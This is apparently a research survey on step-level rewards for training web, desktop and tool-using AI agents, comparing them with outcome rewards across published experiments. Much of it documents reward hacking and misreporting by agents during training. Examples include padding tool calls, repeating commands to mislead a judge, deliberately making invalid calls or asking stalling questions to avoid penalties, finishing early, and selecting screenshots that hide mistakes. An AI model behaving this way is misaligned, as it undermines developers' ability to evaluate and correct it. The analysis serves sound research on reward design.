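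The method by Shang and colleagues ran on both tests and scored only 39.9 in F1 on CUAStepBench, so most of the gap can't come from using different judges. On *CUARewardBench*, its published rates were 73.9% of bad actions caught and 12.2% of good ones wrongly flagged, which corresponds to an F1 of about 79 for bad actions. CUAStepBench has 500 wrong steps and about 5,130 correct ones. At the same two rates, the method would catch 370 errors there but raise 626 false alarms, and its F1 would fall to about 49. The scarcity of errors therefore explains about 30 points of the 39-point drop. The rest comes mainly from missed errors, because the method caught only 57.2% of them on CUAStepBench, while its false alarm rate stayed at about 13%.

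The CUAStepBench figures are more relevant to training, which requires a score for every step and not just the decisive ones. If a developer penalised each step that this method flagged there, about 69% of the penalties would fall on correct steps. Errors are rare here, so the arithmetic is the same as for a success judge on hard tasks, where successes are rare.

A judge can be more reliable if it is allowed to abstain. *CUARewardBench* combines three model-and-prompt pairs and gives a verdict only when all three agree. About 82% of the actions it approves are good and 85% of those it rejects are bad, but it reaches a verdict on about 45% of actions. The paper does not test this method in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether abstaining would discard the steps that a policy most needs to learn from.

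### What remains of the two objections

The objection that steps are hard to define is weaker for agents than for mathematical reasoning, because each action and the observation after it can be treated as one step. A developer still has to define what makes a step good, but can choose one definition and apply it consistently.

Labelling steps is still a problem for agents, and the nature of the problem depends on who controls the site. In mathematics, a known answer is enough to label steps by repeated continuation, but an agent's developer needs a way to check success and a site that can return to an earlier state. On a purpose-built site, a program may be able to score the steps, as Lean's software does for proofs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes WebStep, a set of ten such sites modelled on real ones. Each runs on a formal description of its possible states, so a program can track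 what every action changes. A coding agent and human reviewers have to build that description for each site.

On a live site, the developer usually has neither resets nor a formal description. The labels then have to come from demonstrations that cover only some valid routes, or from models that still miss many mistakes.

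## Long tasks and the value of step rewards

Labels for an agent's steps are expensive and contain many errors, so a developer needs a good reason to train on them. The usual reason is that the tasks are long. An agent may complete a long task so rarely that a training run produces almost no successes, and when it does succeed, a single reward doesn't show which of several dozen actions were responsible. Step rewards could help with both problems, but so could other methods.

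### Ten, thirty and sixty steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and can never repair an error. It then completes a task of n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for 10 steps, 4.2% for 30 and 0.18% for 60.

GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if their rewards differ. If the agent succeeds with probability s, a group of eight pass-or-fail attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

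1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸

The policy can learn from about 97% of groups on the 10-step task, 29% on the 30-step task and 1.4% on the 60-step task. At 60 steps, that is about one group in 70, so each useful group takes roughly 560 attempts.

A good step reward could make failed attempts useful for training. Under these assumptions, a failed 60-step attempt contains about nine correct steps, on average, before its first error. An accurate PRM would reward the correct steps before the error and penalise the error itself, even in a group where every attempt failed.

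But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the one about repairs. In the refund example, the agent opens a wrong order in step 4 and goes back in step 5. If repairs take no extra steps, an agent that repairs half of its errors is effectively 95% reliable at each step, and one that repairs nine in ten is 99% reliable.

| Errors repaired | Success at 10, 30 and 60 steps | Groups with both a success and a failure |
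|---|---|---|
| None | 35%, 4.2%, 0.18% | 97%, 29%, 1.4% |
| Half | 60%, 21%, 4.6% | 98%, 86%, 31% |
| Nine in ten | 90%, 74%, 55% | 55%, 91%, 99% |

In the last row, longer tasks are more useful for training than short ones because the agent nearly always succeeds on the short ones. Length harms training only by lowering the success rate.

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often agents can recover. In its tests of agents that complete tasks through chains of tool calls, success fell sharply as tasks required more calls. When the researchers took failed attempts back one step, 95% were still unrecoverable, and after four steps 76% were, so most failures began well before the end. This supports the assumption only in part, because the failed attempts exclude those in which the agent repaired its mistake and succeeded.

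The assumption of independence also makes long tasks look harder than they are. Suppose that steps are 98% reliable on half of the 60-step tasks and 82% reliable on the other half. The average step is still 90% reliable, but the average success rate is about 15% instead of 0.18%, and 47% of groups contain both a success and a failure. Nearly all of those groups come from the easier half. Real collections of tasks are likely to be uneven in this way, so outcome rewards would work on many long tasks but provide almost no training signal on the hardest ones.

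### What an outcome can teach about steps

Even where successes occur, one number per attempt might seem to require far more data than one number per step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not. They start with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with H steps and a total reward R but no step rewards. The learner looks for the step-reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals:

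r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(τ) − R)², summed over the recorded attempts

where r(τ) is the sum of r over the steps of attempt τ. If attempts that tick the wrong item consistently end with a lower total, the fit assigns the loss to that click. The learner can then pass the inferred step rewards to any algorithm that needs them.

Their theorem limits how wrong these rewards can be about a policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant factor,

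|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N)

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, J_r̂(π) is its expected reward according to r̂, N is the number of recorded attempts and |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state at that step to how often the policy that collected the data did.

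The error grows with a power of H and not exponentially, which is what "no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon" means. Those factors can still be large. To keep the same guarantee when tasks grow from 10 steps to 60, N has to grow by a factor of 6³, or 216, if C stays the same. (This is an upper limit, so a learner may need less.)

Whether C stays the same depends on the task. Suppose an agent fills in a form with 60 fields, where the total reward is the share of fields filled in correctly and a mistake in one field doesn't affect the others. If the agent gets each field right 90% of the time, it completes the whole form correctly in only 0.18% of attempts, but the right entry for any given field appears in 90% of attempts. For a policy that makes no mistakes, C is therefore 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the rarity of perfect attempts hardly matters.

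In a 60-step task where any error takes the agent off the right path for good, the agent completes the last correct step in only 0.18% of attempts, so C is 1/0.0018, or about 556. C is also large if the agent's state is its whole history, because only one route leads to each late state. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak, so it offers the least evidence against step rewards in the example where the case for them is strongest.

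Poor coverage is a problem for recorded step rewards too. If the data rarely include the last 20 steps of a task, the agent can't learn what to do there from finer scoring of the same data. A step reward given during training can also lead the policy to reach those late steps more often, which changes the data it learns from. This theorem does not cover that effect.

Jia and colleagues also analyse training in which the learner can run new attempts and check them. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal step reward, while the expected future reward of an action can lead to worse policies. Suppose an agent completes 70% of refunds from its current page, and it makes a click that changes nothing. The expected reward after the click is still 0.7, so a PRM of the kind Choudhury describes would give the click a good score. But the click's advantage is zero, because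 it brings the agent no closer to the refund.

The researchers conclude that if step rewards do better in practice, the reason is probably a limitation of the algorithms used with outcome rewards. GRPO has such a limitation because it doesn't infer which steps mattered.

### Step credit without a learned scorer

One way to infer this is to compare what happened after different actions in the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that looks for states that recur within a group of attempts at the same task, such as a page that several attempts visit. For each action taken from such a state, GiGPO computes the discounted reward that followed, as Choudhury's method does, and compares it with the average for all actions taken from that state. It then adds the resulting step advantage, with a chosen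 weight, to the usual advantage of the whole attempt.

In the refund example, the successful agent visits the second page of the order list twice. It opens the wrong order in step 4, returns, opens the right one in step 6 and finishes in step 12. Suppose another attempt reaches the same page, clicks through to the third page and never finds the order. With a discount factor of 0.95, the three actions have returns of 0.66, 0.74 and 0, which average 0.47. Subtracting this average, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives step advantages of +0.20 for opening the wrong order, +0.27 for opening the right one and −0.47 for going to the third page.

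The ranking is correct, but the wrong order still gets a positive advantage because the attempt later succeeded. It ranks below the right order only because it came earlier, so its reward is discounted more. With more attempts that pass through the same page, the comparison would also reflect how often each choice leads to failure.

GiGPO needs no PRM and no extra attempts, and its additional computation took less than 0.002% of training time. Feng and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using ALFWorld, where an attempt can take 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated online store. It beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop. Both methods used the same outcome rewards, which suggests that developers can get part of what they want from a PRM without using one. *State2State* (2026), a later paper on training agents, uses GiGPO to test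 whether its own method still helps when the training algorithm already assigns credit to individual steps.

GiGPO matches only the current state, so it finds more matches than Choudhury's method, which compares whole histories. On a live site, small differences between page loads could still prevent a match, and two pages that look identical can have different records on the server. The bigger limitation is that GiGPO improves credit assignment but doesn't solve the problem of rare success. If all eight attempts fail, every return is zero and so is every step advantage.

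Easier starting tasks address the rarity of success. In the 60-step example, a developer could start the agent 10 steps from the end, where it succeeds 35% of the time and 97% of groups are useful. Once each of those 10 steps is 99% reliable, training can start 20 steps from the end, where the agent succeeds 32% of the time. If this continues, success is least likely in the last stage, which has 50 learned steps and 10 new ones, but the agent still succeeds 21% of the time and 85% of groups are useful.

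This requires a site that can start the agent partway through a task, which is possible on simulated sites but usually not on live ones. On a live site, a developer can instead break hard tasks into simpler ones, as Xue, Liao and colleagues did.

### Adding step scores to an outcome reward

To isolate the effect of a learned step reward, an experiment needs two training runs with the same model, tasks, algorithm and outcome reward, one with step scores and one without. Shang and colleagues come closest to this. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on desktop tasks from OSWorld, with eight attempts per task and at most 30 steps per attempt. The advantage of step t in attempt i was

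Aᵢₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + 0.5 · Aᵢₜ(step)

where the first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage and the second is the step's score, normalised over all steps of all eight attempts. When every attempt fails, the first term is zero but the second still favours some actions over others. The step scores came from the method described in the previous section, which judges actions in groups that share a subgoal. The researchers also ran the same training with step scores from SeekJudge.

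| Training | Chrome (%) | Impress (%) | Calc (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 32.1 | 7.6 | 22.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 37.0 | 41.6 | 12.8 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward + SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3 | 41.1 | 14.9 | 31.4 |
| Outcome reward + subgoal-group step scores | 43.4 | 43.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |

These are averages over three runs. (The paper also gives single-run results, which may come from the best runs, since they are higher than the averages for every method and application.) The outcome reward alone raised success by 7.8 points, and the subgoal-group scores added another 4.1. SeekJudge's scores added only 1.0 point.

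Shang and colleagues report no error margins. In similar experiments by Wan and colleagues, test results had a standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated runs. If the noise is comparable here, the 4.1-point gain is probably real, while the 1.0 point could be chance. The step scores came from a model with 27 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of the policy, so the policy may have learned from a stronger model's judgement as well as from more frequent rewards.

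Wan and colleagues tried SeekJudge's step scores in two ways. The first was their standard reward, which adds the average step score to the score for the whole attempt. UI-TARS trained on Impress with this reward succeeded on 38.8% of test tasks, against 33.6% when trained without the step scores. The comparison isolates the effect of the step scores, but it covers one model and one application. Given the run-to-run variation above, a difference of 5.2 points between two runs is a little under two standard errors. SeekJudge's pass-or-fail version reached 35.9%, so part of the gain may only make up for a weak result from the whole-attempt score alone.

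In the other version, each step's score also counted towards that step's advantage. This tests credit assignment more directly, and Wan and colleagues ran it on both of their base models and all three applications. The table shows the change in test success compared with using the averaged scores.

| Base model | Chrome (points) | Impress (points) | Operating system (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
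| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

The average change is −1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.15, so there is no sign of a benefit. The two largest changes have opposite signs and come from the smallest test set. These results and the 1.0-point gain that Shang and colleagues found suggest that SeekJudge, which misses about two-thirds of wrong steps, is too inaccurate to improve credit assignment much.

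### Judging actions before they happen

*PRO-CUA* updates the policy on single actions, so no reward has to be spread over a long attempt. The policy first attempts tasks on live websites, and the training program records the states it reaches. For each recorded state, the policy then proposes several actions, a PRM marks each one as good or bad without executing it, and GRPO compares them as a group.

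The researchers compared the PRM with a rule that rewarded a proposed action if it matched the one taken in a successful attempt. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the same states with each reward. Its success rate on WebVoyager, as judged by GPT-5, was 27.5% before training. It rose to 34.7% with the matching rule, 36.6% with a 4-billion-parameter PRM and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini as the PRM.

Of the two PRMs, the small one approved more than 70% of proposals on average and GPT-5-mini about half. This difference in strictness had little effect on the policy, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. A PRM that is equally lenient towards every proposal in a state therefore does no harm, but one that is lenient only towards certain mistakes still could.

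These training states all came from successful attempts. The full method also trains on states from failed ones, where matching is impossible, and reached 42.4%. The extra states seem to have contributed more than the change in reward. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the full method did no better than matching on Online-Mind2Web, another set of live tasks (28.8% against 29.9%).

The experiment shows that a PRM can be a better source of step rewards than a demonstration, mainly because it can score situations the demonstration never reached. These results do not show that step rewards beat outcome rewards, because matching the demonstration is itself a step reward and the researchers did not train a policy by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone.

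### Milestones from past successes

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards on phone tasks: the outcome alone, a step reward from GPT-4o, and the paper's own method, ADMIRE. For the step reward, GPT-4o judged whether each action helped, yes or no, and this judgement had a weight of 0.3, presumably on top of the outcome reward.

ADMIRE works as follows:

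1. When the policy first completes a task, GPT-4o turns that attempt into a short list of milestones. It revises the list when a later success takes a better route.
2. At each step, a small language model compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone. If the two are similar enough, the agent has reached the milestone.
3. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward.
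4. In a failed attempt, every step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K is the number on the list. Steps that reach a milestone earn a bonus.

ADMIRE is still a learned reward, although a developer can read its criteria. One model writes the list of milestones and another computes the similarity, with results that agreed with human judgement on 81.3% of test pairs. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless describe the milestones as verifiable, since the comparison follows a fixed rule.

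| Training reward | AndroidWorld, 3B model (%) | AndroidWorld, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o's judgement of each step | 27.5 | 36.2 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 |

Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained policies on simpler phone tasks, and ran all three rewards on ALFWorld and WebShop with three training algorithms, making ten comparisons in total. ADMIRE beat the outcome reward in every one, by 5.9 points on average. GPT-4o's step judgements beat the outcome reward in seven, and their average gain across all ten was 1.4 points, so asking a capable model to judge each action added little.

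The results by difficulty seem to support the argument from length. On AndroidWorld's hard tasks, which tend to need more steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate was 14.3% before training. It fell to 9.5% with the outcome reward, stayed at 14.3% with GPT-4o's judgements and rose to 19.0% with ADMIRE. But these rates correspond to 3, 2, 3 and 4 tasks out of 21, so they differ by at most two tasks. The results by difficulty also imply an overall success rate of 36.2% for the outcome reward, not the 39.7% in the main comparison, so they may come from a different run.

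ADMIRE also can't help with a task until the policy has completed it once. In these experiments, 83.8% of tasks had milestones after 100 rounds of training and 92.7% had them by the end. At a success rate of 0.18%, as in the 60-step example, a developer would need about 385 attempts for an even chance of a first success. Human-written milestones avoid this delay and worked nearly as well for the larger model, at 41.4% on AndroidWorld.

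### Partial credit for failed attempts

Several of these gains came from grading whole attempts more finely, without identifying which actions were good. SeekJudge's average step score is the same for every step of an attempt, as is the k/K reward that ADMIRE gives to failed attempts. When Zheng and colleagues removed the k/K reward, performance fell more than in any of their other tests.

CITA, Li and colleagues' method for tool-using agents, follows the same pattern. It trains a model to predict how likely the task is to succeed after each possible tool call. During training, it averages these predictions over an attempt, giving more weight to the confident ones, and adds the result to a reward for the whole task. Without this addition, average success across three benchmarks and two base models fell from 49.7% to 44.4%. With or without the addition, the same prediction model also chose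 among the calls the policy proposed, so the comparison shows the reward's effect only in a system that already relied on learned step values.

Partial credit helps because it lets GRPO rank failures. An attempt that found the right order but never submitted the refund gets more reward than one that never found the order, even if all eight attempts failed. An outcome reward based on checkpoints, like those in OSWorld 2.0, would do the same without a PRM.

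There is less evidence that agents benefit from separate credit for each action. The best result for a learned step reward is the 4.1-point gain that Shang and colleagues found. GiGPO achieved its gains without a learned scorer, and the per-step version of SeekJudge produced no gain.

These experiments also provide little evidence about very long tasks. Shang and colleagues stopped attempts at 30 steps, and ADMIRE and PRO-CUA stopped them at 20 during training. Shang and colleagues' starting policy already succeeded on 22.6% of tasks. If that rate applied evenly to every task, 87% of the policy's groups would have contained both a success and a failure. The argument from length is strongest for tasks on which nearly every group fails, and none of these comparisons tests a learned step reward on such tasks alone.

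## How agents exploit step rewards

In mathematics, reward hacking was attributed to wrong step scores and to training that added them up. Both faults carry over to agents. Zheng and colleagues call reward hacking the most notable problem in extending step rewards to open-ended phone tasks. Agents have also collected reward by appearing active and by avoiding whatever the reward measured, and they have exploited programmed scorers as well as learned ones.

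### Actions outside the scorer's training data

The clearest case of a learned step reward failing is AgentPRM, the method whose labels come from averaging many attempts. Choudhury tested it in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, where a typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet within 30 actions. The policy and the PRM were both versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Each round of training has three stages:

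1. The current policy attempts the tasks to produce the labels.
2. The PRM learns to predict these labels.
3. The policy learns to choose actions that the PRM scores highly.

In the third stage, the policy maximises

E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_prev)

where Q(s, a) is the PRM's score for action a in state s, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the policy that began the round, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The game's own verdict on success affects the policy only through the PRM's labels.

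Success on unseen games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round it levelled off because the policy had begun to exploit the PRM in situations its training data didn't cover. Training a new PRM on new attempts allowed further progress. The experiment shows that a learned step reward can train a good agent. It doesn't show whether that agent is better than one trained by reinforcement learning on the game's outcome alone, because the experiment didn't include one.

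To test whether too little training data causes hacking, Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts and kept optimising the policy against it. After 400 updates, success began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's average score kept rising. The test sets had 134 and 139 games, so the fall amounts to 16 or 17 games. The paper plots success against the PRM's score only for this PRM, so it doesn't establish that a larger dataset would have prevented the decline.

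This failure came from the scores themselves, not from adding them up. The third stage compares possible responses in the same situation, so an agent gains nothing by taking more steps. In the main experiment, the average number of actions per game fell from 14.9 to 12.7.

Choudhury also tried to detect hacking without measuring success, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. If the policy were exploiting a quirk of one PRM, the others should have given lower scores. Instead, all their scores rose. The PRMs had learned from attempts by the same policy, so they probably had the same gaps. The decline in success is still visible in ALFWorld's game results, but on a live website, a success judge with gaps of its own might miss it.

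### Extra calls that cost nothing

Agents can exploit a step-based reward just as badly when a program computes it. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with software tools that, for example, look up a compound and return its molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, 3.15 on average. One reward they tested was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. The program gives one score per attempt, but computes it by counting correct steps.

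An extra call could raise this reward but never lower it, and the final answer had no effect on it. After 100 updates with this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Its recall of the reference tools rose from 86% before training to 98%, but the share of its calls that belonged to the reference chain fell from 85% to 20%. In 97% of attempts, it used up its budget without giving an answer.

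The researchers then replaced recall with F1, which also accounts for precision. If the chain has three calls and the agent makes all three plus 15 others, its recall is 1 but its F1 is only 0.29. With this reward, the same model made 3.06 calls per question and always gave an answer, although the reward still did not depend on the answer's content. Adding precision was enough to fix the problem, at least for models of this size and chains this short.

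Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, describe the same incentive in a rule-based reward for covering the steps of a reference solution. They penalise calls beyond a limit that grows with the task. When the reference solution has four calls, for example, an agent can make up to six without penalty. Removing the penalty lowered results by about nine points in total across three benchmarks.

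Both repairs require a reference solution. For the refund, a developer would have to list the acceptable actions in advance, and an agent that sensibly used the shop's search box instead of paging through the orders might lose precision. Without such a list, it is hard to say which calls were unnecessary.

A tool reward can also depend on the result. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge that can search for evidence, and rewards tool use only if the judge's final verdict is correct. The judge searched too much when the researchers removed this condition, and too little when they rewarded only the final verdict.

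### Actions that look like diligence

Agents can also learn to imitate the signs of careful work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and use a command line. Their method divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a bug or checking a repair, and scores each stage +1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't. Code checks some of the conditions and a language model judges the rest, so the reward is partly learned.

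One condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, but the researchers point out that an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times. To measure such behaviour, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates without the rule-based penalty they normally use against it, which a later section describes. The resulting agent reread files and ran commands that only printed text. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than an agent trained with the penalty.

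The agent trained without the penalty solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of software repair, and the agent trained with it solved 56.0%. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so training helped even when the agent exploited the reward.

Giving the stage scores a small weight does not limit the damage when every attempt in a group fails. The method uses stage scores only in these groups and in groups where at least three-quarters of attempts succeed. In a failed attempt, a stage verdict moves the reward by only 0.2, while the outcome is worth +1 or −1. But when every attempt fails, the outcome is the same for all of them, so only the stage scores differ. If half of the steps in a stage have a reward of −0.8 and half have −1.2, dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.02 would produce the same advantages. The outcome also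 can't correct a wrong step score in these groups.

The judge could be exploited without being wrong often. Wang, Friedland and colleagues had a strong model audit 5,912 stage verdicts from their training data, and it found that 4.84% were wrong. As with the success judges discussed earlier, a low average error rate offers little protection if the policy can repeat behaviour the judge gets wrong.

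Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, document a more severe case with a fully learned step reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, which involves choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. One training run used only an outcome reward. A second run added a language model's score for every turn, weighted half as much as the outcome. Late in the second run, which lasted 50 updates, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

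| | Untrained model | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward + turn scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 |
| Attempts cut off by a budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% |
| Score for choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 |
| Score for sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 |

The agent trained with turn scores kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. Its score for choosing shots also fell. A program computes that score by comparing the agent's choice with the shots in the real trailer, so the decline can't be an outcome judge's error.

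Summing scores wasn't the cause here either, because the training compared each turn's score with the scores for the same turn in other attempts, so extra turns added no reward on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspecting footage and reflecting on it helped at first, but that continued training made the agent do both too often. The judge may have given higher scores for looking at the footage again than for finishing.

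The same turn scores helped with sound and transitions, the longest of the tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns with the outcome reward alone. This supports the argument that step rewards become more useful as tasks get longer. It also shows that the same reward can help on one kind of task and ruin performance on another.

### Avoiding whatever the reward measures

An agent can also protect its reward by doing less. *S1-VL* (2026), a technical report on a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific questions about images, describes training in which the model could write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. The original reward was

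R = 0.5 · (answer) + 0.3 · (consistency) + 0.2 · (tool efficiency)

A program computed the efficiency score, which was 1 for zero or one tool calls and lower for more. A language model judged consistency by checking whether the agent's reasoning supported its answer and, if the agent had cropped the image, whether the crop showed what was needed to answer. The agent could get the full efficiency score and avoid the check on the crop by never cropping, and it soon stopped using tools.

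If consistency is the average of whichever checks apply, a correct answer with reasoning that supports it originally earned 1.0 without tools and 0.85 with one useless crop. To remove this incentive to avoid tools, the developers set the efficiency score to 0 for attempts with no tool calls, halved that score's weight, and added a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool at least once. This stopped the collapse. Under the new formula, however, the attempt without tools earns 0.8 and the one with a useless crop still earns 0.85, so a pointless call now earns slightly more than none, even when the question requires no tool.

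Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reports that its agent Composer learned two ways to avoid lower rewards during training. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor then began to count these calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

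Agents can also avoid difficult work by finishing early. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that navigates between screens by choosing "click" or "complete". In one run, the agent learned to choose "complete" too soon, and its attempts became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The paper describes the feedback in such cases as relatively sparse, so this kind of exploit does not require more frequent scores.

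### Control over the evidence

In mathematics, the PRM reads only the problem and what the policy writes. It can still check a line such as "there are 15 multiples" by counting, because the problem contains all the necessary facts. An agent's scorer usually needs facts about a website or a computer that it sees only if the agent displays them. If the agent changes the customer's delivery address by mistake during the refund and never opens the account page again, the later screenshots can show a correct refund without showing the changed address.

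Some methods give the agent even more control over the evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, which trains agents to complete a task and to select screenshots that prove they completed it. This gives the judge less irrelevant material to review, but it can also reward the agent for selecting screenshots that hide its mistakes.

Even a complete record may not show whether a step contributed anything. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that make correctly formatted searches before answering a question but don't use the results, so changing the results doesn't change the answer. The paper calls this tool-call hacking and traces it to training that rewards only the format of the calls and the final answer. A scorer given a sensible search followed by a correct answer could easily credit the search, although the model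 might have answered correctly without it. One sign the paper cites is that an agent's calls became concentrated on fewer tools during training, but this is weak evidence by itself, since the agent might have learned which tool works best.

Exploits are harder to detect in long attempts. In Lean4AgenticRL, the judge reads the record in chunks of up to 16,384 tokens, and its most common errors came from long runs that exceeded this limit and left it with incomplete evidence. A policy could learn to produce so much output that the judge doesn't read the part containing a mistake, although Wang, Friedland and colleagues don't report that theirs did.

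Longer attempts also give a policy more chances to find a scoring error it can exploit. Suppose a step scorer wrongly rewards 5% of useless actions, independently of one another. An attempt with 12 such actions has a 46% chance of receiving at least one false reward, and an attempt with 60 has a 95% chance. An agent can repeat some of these actions by undoing them. If a program gives credit whenever an item goes from unticked to ticked, the agent can untick it and tick it again for more credit, because a scorer that checks only the latest change counts each new tick as progress.

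### Density or learned scoring

The main exploits compare as follows:

| Task | What computed the exploited reward | How often it gave a score | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | Learned PRM | Every action | Chose actions that the PRM overrated |
| Chemistry questions | Program | Once per attempt | Made extra tool calls |
| Software repair | Program and language model | Every stage | Repeated commands |
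| Trailer editing | Language model | Every turn | Kept inspecting without finishing |
| Image questions | Program and language model | Once per attempt | Stopped using tools |

Frequent scoring explains less of the danger than the mathematical experiments might suggest, since the chemistry and image models exploited rewards that arrived once per attempt. Those rewards were exploitable because they measured how the agent worked, such as how many calls it made, which the agent could change without doing the task better. Scoring every step makes this problem more likely because the developer has to reward something other than the final result. But step scores can also help. In Lean4AgenticRL, a program's penalties for individual commands nearly eliminated the repetition that had misled the judge.

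Once a developer has corrected how step scores add up, most of the remaining danger probably comes from learned scoring. In the chemistry experiment, the flaw was visible in the formula, and one term removed it. In the household game and in trailer editing, extra steps didn't add to the total, but the policies still found actions that the scorer overrated. Changing the formula can't correct those ratings. This is a judgement based on separate experiments. To measure how much each problem contributes, researchers would have to train the same agent with learned and rule-based scores, testing each kind both at every step and once per attempt.

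There is also little evidence from large training runs. The experiments in the table used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Wang, Friedland and colleagues applied their full method to a 304-billion-parameter model for 40 updates and raised its success on a test of command-line tasks from 67.3% to 72.9%. However, they measured the effect of removing the penalty only on the 9-billion-parameter model.

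Reports from production systems give fewer details. Cursor describes the exploits but doesn't say how often they occurred. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how a bonus for working in parallel can lead a coordinating model to start sub-agents that do nothing useful. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, added a second reward term to counter this and reduced both terms to zero during training, but they didn't publish the exact schedule. A larger policy might find more flaws in the scorer, but a larger scorer might have fewer, and these reports don't show which effect is stronger.

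## Side effects outside the task

Most of the exploits described so far wasted computing time or produced a worse agent. An agent on a real website can also take actions the task didn't call for, such as sending a message, buying something or deleting a record, even when it completes the task correctly. These side effects have no counterpart in mathematics, and they strengthen the arguments both for and against step rewards.

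### Full marks for a changed address

In attempt 4 of the refund example, the agent also changed the customer's delivery address. An evaluator that does not check the account details still gives the attempt full marks, so every step, including the click that saved the new address, gets an advantage of +1.29.

Comparing the shop's whole database with a reference copy would catch the address change, but training would then discourage the correct refund steps just as strongly. The comparison would also miss some side effects. If the agent changed the address and later changed it back, the final database would match the copy, even if a parcel had gone to the wrong house in between.

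### Penalising one click

A step reward can penalise the address change alone. Suppose a developer follows Shang and colleagues and adds half of each step's normalised score to the outcome advantage, and the eight attempts contain 96 steps in total. If the scorer gives the address change 0 and every other step 1, the change has a normalised score of −9.7. Its total advantage is then 1.29 − 4.87 = −3.58, so training discourages the change even though the attempt passed.

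False alarms weaken this penalty. Suppose the scorer also wrongly scores 12 harmless steps as 0, a false alarm rate close to that of Shang and colleagues' own method on CUAStepBench. Each flagged step then gets a normalised score of only −2.5. Half of that almost exactly cancels the outcome advantage, leaving the address change with an advantage of +0.03. Giving the step scores more weight would restore the penalty but also punish the 12 harmless steps more.

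A scorer can also judge an action before the agent carries it out, as in PRO-CUA. If the agent proposes to click "save address", the training program can mark the proposal as bad without sending the click to the site. The policy learns from the mistake, and no parcel goes to the wrong address. An outcome reward can't be used this way because it requires a finished attempt. However, the scorer has to predict what the click will do.

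The same scorer could also reward the harmful click. Suppose the refund form won't continue because the account's postcode doesn't match the payment card's. The agent edits the address, the error message disappears and the next page opens. A scorer that measures progress towards submitting the request would probably rate the edit highly, because it removed the obstacle.

An agent may try harmful actions under any reward, but a step reward that mistakenly favours them makes them more frequent during training. If a run includes 50,000 attempts and the agent wrongly changes a customer's address in 0.5% of them, it changes 250 addresses. A reset undoes these changes on a simulated shop, but on a live one customers have to notice and correct them.

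### How well judges notice side effects

Whether step rewards would reduce side effects depends on how well a model can recognise them. The experts who labelled AgentRewardBench's attempts for success also judged separately whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. Buying several irrelevant products along with the right one would count, whether or not the agent completed the task. Lù and colleagues' recall figures imply that the experts found such actions in 72 of the 1,106 attempts in the test set, or 6.5%.

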